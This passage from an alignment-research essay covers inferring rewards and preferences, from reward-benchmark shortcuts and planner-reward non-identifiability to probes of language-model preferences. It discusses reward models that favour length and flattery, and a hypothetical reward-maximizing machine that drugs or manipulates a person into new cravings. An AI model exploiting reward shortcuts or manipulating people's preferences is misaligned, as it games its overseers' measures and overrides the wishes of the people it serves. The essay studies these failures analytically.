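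The data that researchers use to test reward models can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched the RewardBench2 benchmark for superficial features that predict which answers the benchmark counts as better. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest features concerned things such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted an answer's label every time. In the instruction-following part, none of 95 candidate features passed the test, either because there were no shortcuts or because the search wasn't able to describe them. A reward model could therefore do well on some parts of the benchmark by relying on shortcuts.

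One remedy is to divide a reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that this made rewards much less sensitive to length and flattery of the user. On math problems, the standard reward models in the comparison strongly favored shorter answers, so a fixed length penalty would have made their bias worse.

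Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of each answer. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the reward model alone was not the cause.

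An ordinary benchmark can't detect this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. This is because the trained model will produce answers outside the set, just as the feeding robot reached positions outside its data. They also prove that examining what the newly trained model writes, and tracking several features at once, can distinguish the three cases. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported the evidence needed to confirm success.

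One can also work backward from a trained language model to a reward, which is a one-step form of IRL. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy when training penalizes departures from the original model:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(R(x, y)/τ).

Here π₀ is the original model, x the prompt, y the answer and τ the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = τ ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + b(x),

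where b(x) can be any function of the prompt, since it adds the same amount to every answer. The inferred reward is the logarithm of the policy again, this time relative to the original model. It fits perfectly, but if the language model prefers long answers, the inferred reward will too. An observer who wanted to know whether the developers had rewarded length or thoroughness would still have to find out what other training would produce, or add an assumption about which of the two a reward may depend on.

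### Accidents and deliberate constructions

A reward for long answers and a policy-copying reward both fit the data by depending on the wrong facts, but they arise differently. A learned reward favors length by accident, because long answers were often good ones in the training data. Enough comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones would expose the error, if people judged them correctly. A few examples with the spoon behind the patient's head would likewise have corrected the feeding robot's reward. But a theorist can rebuild the policy-copying reward to fit any new behavior.

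The two problems occur together when we don't know how people make their judgments. Someone who keeps choosing the longer answer may want more detail or may mistake length for effort. These two planner-reward pairs produce the same choices, so more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once we know the prompt and the other features. This definition is clear, but applying it requires knowing the true reward. Tien and colleagues knew it because they had written the rewards. With real people, calling length spurious is partly a normative assumption.

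The experiments therefore provide good evidence that accurate predictions on familiar cases don't guarantee a sensible reward. They provide much weaker evidence about how often deliberately contrived rewards would be selected if nothing excluded them, because the methods mostly do exclude them. For example, Shah and colleagues' rewards couldn't depend on actions, and none of Tien and colleagues' networks received the date.

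The closest thing to a degenerate pair came from Shah and colleagues' system when it learned the planner and the rewards together, without starting from an optimal planner. They rearranged the walls, then tested how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Value of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together, with no optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
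| Learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning, with biases ignored | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method with the best predictions inferred the worst reward. Exact planning predicted few moves partly because several moves were often equally good, and the reward didn't determine which one the demonstrator would take. In the first row, the inferred reward had the same low value for all twelve demonstrators, so it probably contained almost no information about what any of them wanted. The learned planner must have predicted the moves with almost no help from the reward, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. This pair of planner and reward came from ordinary training rather than deliberate construction, and an observer who chose between the methods by their predictions would have picked it.

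## What can be settled by assumptions about people or by looking inside the agent?

People seldom misjudge one another's goals in this way. When Ann sips her coffee, grimaces and pours it away, her friend concludes that she reached for the wrong jar, and most other observers would agree. Yet the results about planners and rewards apply to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these assumptions normative because they are about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake.

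Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as any assumption that favors one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. Examples include "people are not always anti-rational" and Lewis's principle of charity. No observation can confirm such an assumption, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward rather than as a way to discover an existing reward. On this view, the assumption can't be true or false, though we can judge it to be a better or worse definition. A reader objected that this presupposes there are no moral facts for the assumption to get right.

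People's verdicts often match, which is evidence that they share these assumptions. Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* adds that most people think drunkenness makes us less rational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and that some people changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. The shared assumptions may therefore settle the clear cases but leave open many that a helper would face.

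One candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are truthful. Suppose someone receives either a sword or a phone, and says they are happy after getting the sword but unhappy after getting the phone. If we assume these statements are truthful, we can conclude that the person prefers the sword, whereas otherwise they might just like saying those words. The person could still be anti-rational, because they might want to lie about liking the sword and fail at it. If they also keep trying to get the sword, a simplicity prior helps, because an anti-rational explanation now needs one planner for getting gifts and another for talking about them.

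The assumption fails when someone thanks a beloved relative for an awful present. A commenter suggests another exception, a hypothetical person who regrets every choice. Listing all such exceptions would make the assumption complicated again.

### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what looking inside an agent could add. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* gives an earlier version of the example with different cards and credits the idea to Xavier O'Rourke.

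Alice is playing poker against Bob. The five cards they share are the 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦, and Alice holds the K♣ and K♥, which gives her a full house. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means paying to compare hands, or fold and let Bob win. She may want money, or she may want to attract Bob and think that a big win will flatter him. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

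| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the two tens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | call | fold |
| She wants Bob to win | fold | call |

Alice calls. This rules out two of the four combinations but neither of the goals.

Watching Alice for longer would usually help, for example by showing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, but it might not be conclusive. She could have played hard for money all evening because Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent, and people often lie about both poker and attraction. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong grants that we could probably tell what she wants in practice, but says this is because we already interpret her other behavior using assumptions about humans. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation like someone who wants money, though we wouldn't recognize it as human.

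Now suppose Alice is running one of two short programs. Both receive her cards, the shared cards and a record of Bob's behavior.

| Program | How it estimates Alice's chance of winning | When it calls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | from the cards | if the chance is above 0.5 |
| Love | from Bob's behavior | if the chance is below 0.5 |

If the first program's estimate is 0.999 and the second's is 0.2, both call. They would act differently if Bob looked nervous, but an observer who can read the code doesn't have to wait for that to see that the first program is evidently trying to win and the second is trying to lose.

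Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. If the number called "chance of winning" in the second program is really Bob's chance, then a player who wants money and judges opponents by their manner would call when it is below 0.5. Determining what the variables mean is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system get their meaning.

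An observer could test the label by making Bob act more confidently. If the number falls, it probably tracks Alice's chance of winning. But the programmer might still have meant the program to win money and typed "below" instead of "above" by mistake. An observer can see from the code which comparison the program makes, but not whether the programmer intended it.

### A short search for a complicated goal

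When an agent's program really does contain a separate goal and planner, a short procedure can sometimes find the goal, however complicated it is. Armstrong describes one in *Normative assumptions need not be complex*. It reads the agent's code and looks for three things:

- a component that takes a history and returns a number
- a component that takes the first component and a history, and returns an action
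- a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running the second component on the first.

If the procedure finds all three, it reports the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero.

These instructions might take a few thousand bits even if the reward component takes a billion, just as "the last chapter" is a short phrase however long the chapter is. The argument about Occam's razor doesn't rule this out, because the procedure reads the program the agent runs, which contains information that its policy lacks. The procedure would report the policy-copying reward only if the agent's program contained that reward and used it to choose actions.

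As described, though, the procedure doesn't check whether the planner favors high numbers or low ones, so it could report penalties as rewards. Also requiring that the planner favor higher numbers would fix this in simple cases.

Armstrong describes other limits of the procedure. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The procedure therefore can't always verify the guarantee. Programmers can also obfuscate code to make its parts hard to recognize. And the procedure would return zero for a human brain, which isn't written as a planner that consults a reward function.

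For people, Armstrong wants a longer procedure that includes assumptions about how humans work. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests looking for moments when a person imagines a situation and labels some outcome as better or worse. A commenter replied that we need further assumptions to decide which labels reflect the person's own preferences. For instance, when Ann imagines her father's breakfast, her brain may label coffee as the better drink, but that preference is her father's. The commenter also doubted that neuroscientists could find such labels within ten years, but still considered looking for them the most promising approach to learning people's values.

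*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two ways the search could turn out. A few labeled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, might teach a learning system enough to understand what psychology papers and novels say about preferences, and it could then learn the rest from them. Alternatively, preferences and biases may be so entangled in the brain that every new kind of case needs its own labels, and the system might learn from a psychology paper only that a human wrote it.

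One commenter proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Ann approves of a plan to drink tea and then drinks coffee, an observer can conclude that the difference comes from bias, but only by assuming that her preferences didn't change in between.

Even looking inside the agent may not make this a purely factual question. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argues that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. He was replying to a reader who thought simplicity might still distinguish two physical people, one skillfully pursuing a good outcome and the other pursuing a bad outcome with perfectly reversed skill. Reversing the signs in a description is easy, but a brain that worked in reverse might have to be more complicated.

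### When someone changes what a person wants

Suppose a company can leave Ann alone or give her a drug that makes her drink coffee every morning. If left alone, she drinks tea, which is worth 1 to her, while coffee is worth 0. Armstrong and Mindermann model such cases by adding a flag to every state. The flag is 1 if somebody has manipulated the person and 0 otherwise. They define a "twisted" reward function that equals the ordinary one when the flag is 0 but rewards whatever the manipulator chose when the flag is 1.

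| How Ann chooses | Her reward | Fits her behavior? | What it implies about the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rationally | twisted | yes | she now wants coffee and gets it |
| Rationally unless drugged | twisted | yes | the drug controls her choices, but they happen to be what she now wants |
| Rationally unless drugged | ordinary | yes | the drug makes her drink coffee although she prefers tea |
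| Always rationally | ordinary | no | she would drink tea even when drugged |

The first and third explanations both fit everything Ann does, but they imply different answers to whether the company has wronged her. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether her preferences may depend on the flag. Banning all such flags would also rule out changes of taste that most people would respect, such as coming to love opera after a music course.

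Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret to detect manipulation. An action overrides a person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their behavior loses them a lot of reward, according to their reward function. Ann loses 1 on each drugged morning under her ordinary reward but nothing under the twisted one, so the test works only after someone has chosen between the two rewards.

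A low prior for the twisted reward may not protect her either. Suppose a machine that maximizes Ann's expected reward gives the twisted reward a probability of only 1 percent. It could make her crave something easy, such as humming over her tea, which would be worth 5 a morning under the twisted reward and would reduce her ordinary enjoyment from 1 to 0.99. The expected value of manipulating her is then

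0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.03,

which is more than the 1 she gets if the machine leaves her alone.

Ordinary mistakes give the machine another reason to interfere. If Ann drank coffee by mistake on a quarter of her mornings, a drug that made her always drink tea would raise her ordinary reward from 0.75 to 1. By the regret test, failing to give her the drug would count as overriding her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

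Reading Ann's brain might not settle whether the new taste is hers. If the drug changed only the part that stores her tastes, a procedure like Armstrong's would find a planner and a reward that worked together normally, and would attribute the new taste to her.

### Goals inside trained models

Researchers can inspect every number in a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a language model would answer a problem correctly. They then zeroed the 1 percent of neurons in a single layer that the probe relied on most. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. In the layer they tested for factual recall, accuracy changed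 by less than four percentage points.

Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons" by analogy with the brain, and describe the evidence about what the neurons do as preliminary. "Value" here means the expected chance of a correct answer, a reward that the researchers chose. Both of Alice's programs estimate her chance of winning, and one uses that estimate to lose, so finding such an estimate in a model doesn't show that the model's goal is to be right.

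Plans are also easier to find than goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers edited the agent's internal state to make it follow a route they had chosen. Edits to the first layer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for edits based on an untrained probe. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plans, but we can know how an agent plans to act without knowing what it values.

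Reading an agent's beliefs can help separate ignorance from indifference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reconstructed a language model's internal map of a grid it was crossing to reach a goal. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on that map, so the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, and overall the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Changing the internal state in a single layer didn't change the model's behavior.

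Other work tries to infer what a model values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies IRL to an agent's internal activity. It scores each possible next state with a weighted sum of the agent's activations in that state. One version fits the weights to the agent's own choices. The data come from inside the agent, but the method still assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so like IRL from behavior, it can mistake systematic errors for preferences.

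*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for preferences. The researchers repeatedly asked two language models to choose which of two tasks to do, and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict these utilities. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. For tasks on a topic left out of its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

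They also tested whether the direction the probe found in the activations affects choices. In Gemma, they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction had no effect. The method produced no comparable effect in Qwen.

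These experiments go beyond fitting behavior because they change something inside the model and its choices change as predicted. But the probe was trained on utilities derived from the model's choices. If the model systematically chose the wrong task by its own standards, the probe would learn that mistake as a preference. Gilg and colleagues also found several independent directions that track preferences on familiar kinds of task, and they say they have shown that such a direction exists, not that it is unique.

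Scores along this direction also depend on the prompt. By default, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points lower than similar harmless ones. With a prompt to play an evil character, it scored the harmful tasks 1.2 points higher than the harmless ones. A comparison probe that used a separate text-encoding model on the same conversations still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the text alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

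The character prompt works much like the flag in the drug example. An observer can say that the model's preferences depend on its character, or that its default preferences are the real ones and the prompt overrides them, and the probe's scores fit both descriptions.

### Contrived readings of a network

An observer can also contrive an interpretation of the agent's internal state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common way to show that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's internal state and the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of the internal state with what it would have been for another input, and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's would.

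Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. So if Alice's two programs made the same decision in every hand, an observer could find either one in a network that played the same way.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they looked for checks the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, the match was perfect even for language models with random internal settings, which had learned nothing. The map itself contained the algorithm, much as the policy-copying reward contains the behavior it is meant to explain. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on new inputs,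 but in these experiments the learned maps also worked on held-out examples.

Allowing only linear maps made the match more informative, because it came close to perfect only after the model had been fully trained. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it can be too strict. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 percent of the squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a linear probe identified only 39.1 percent. An observer who accepted only linear readings would have missed much of what the model had stored about the grid.
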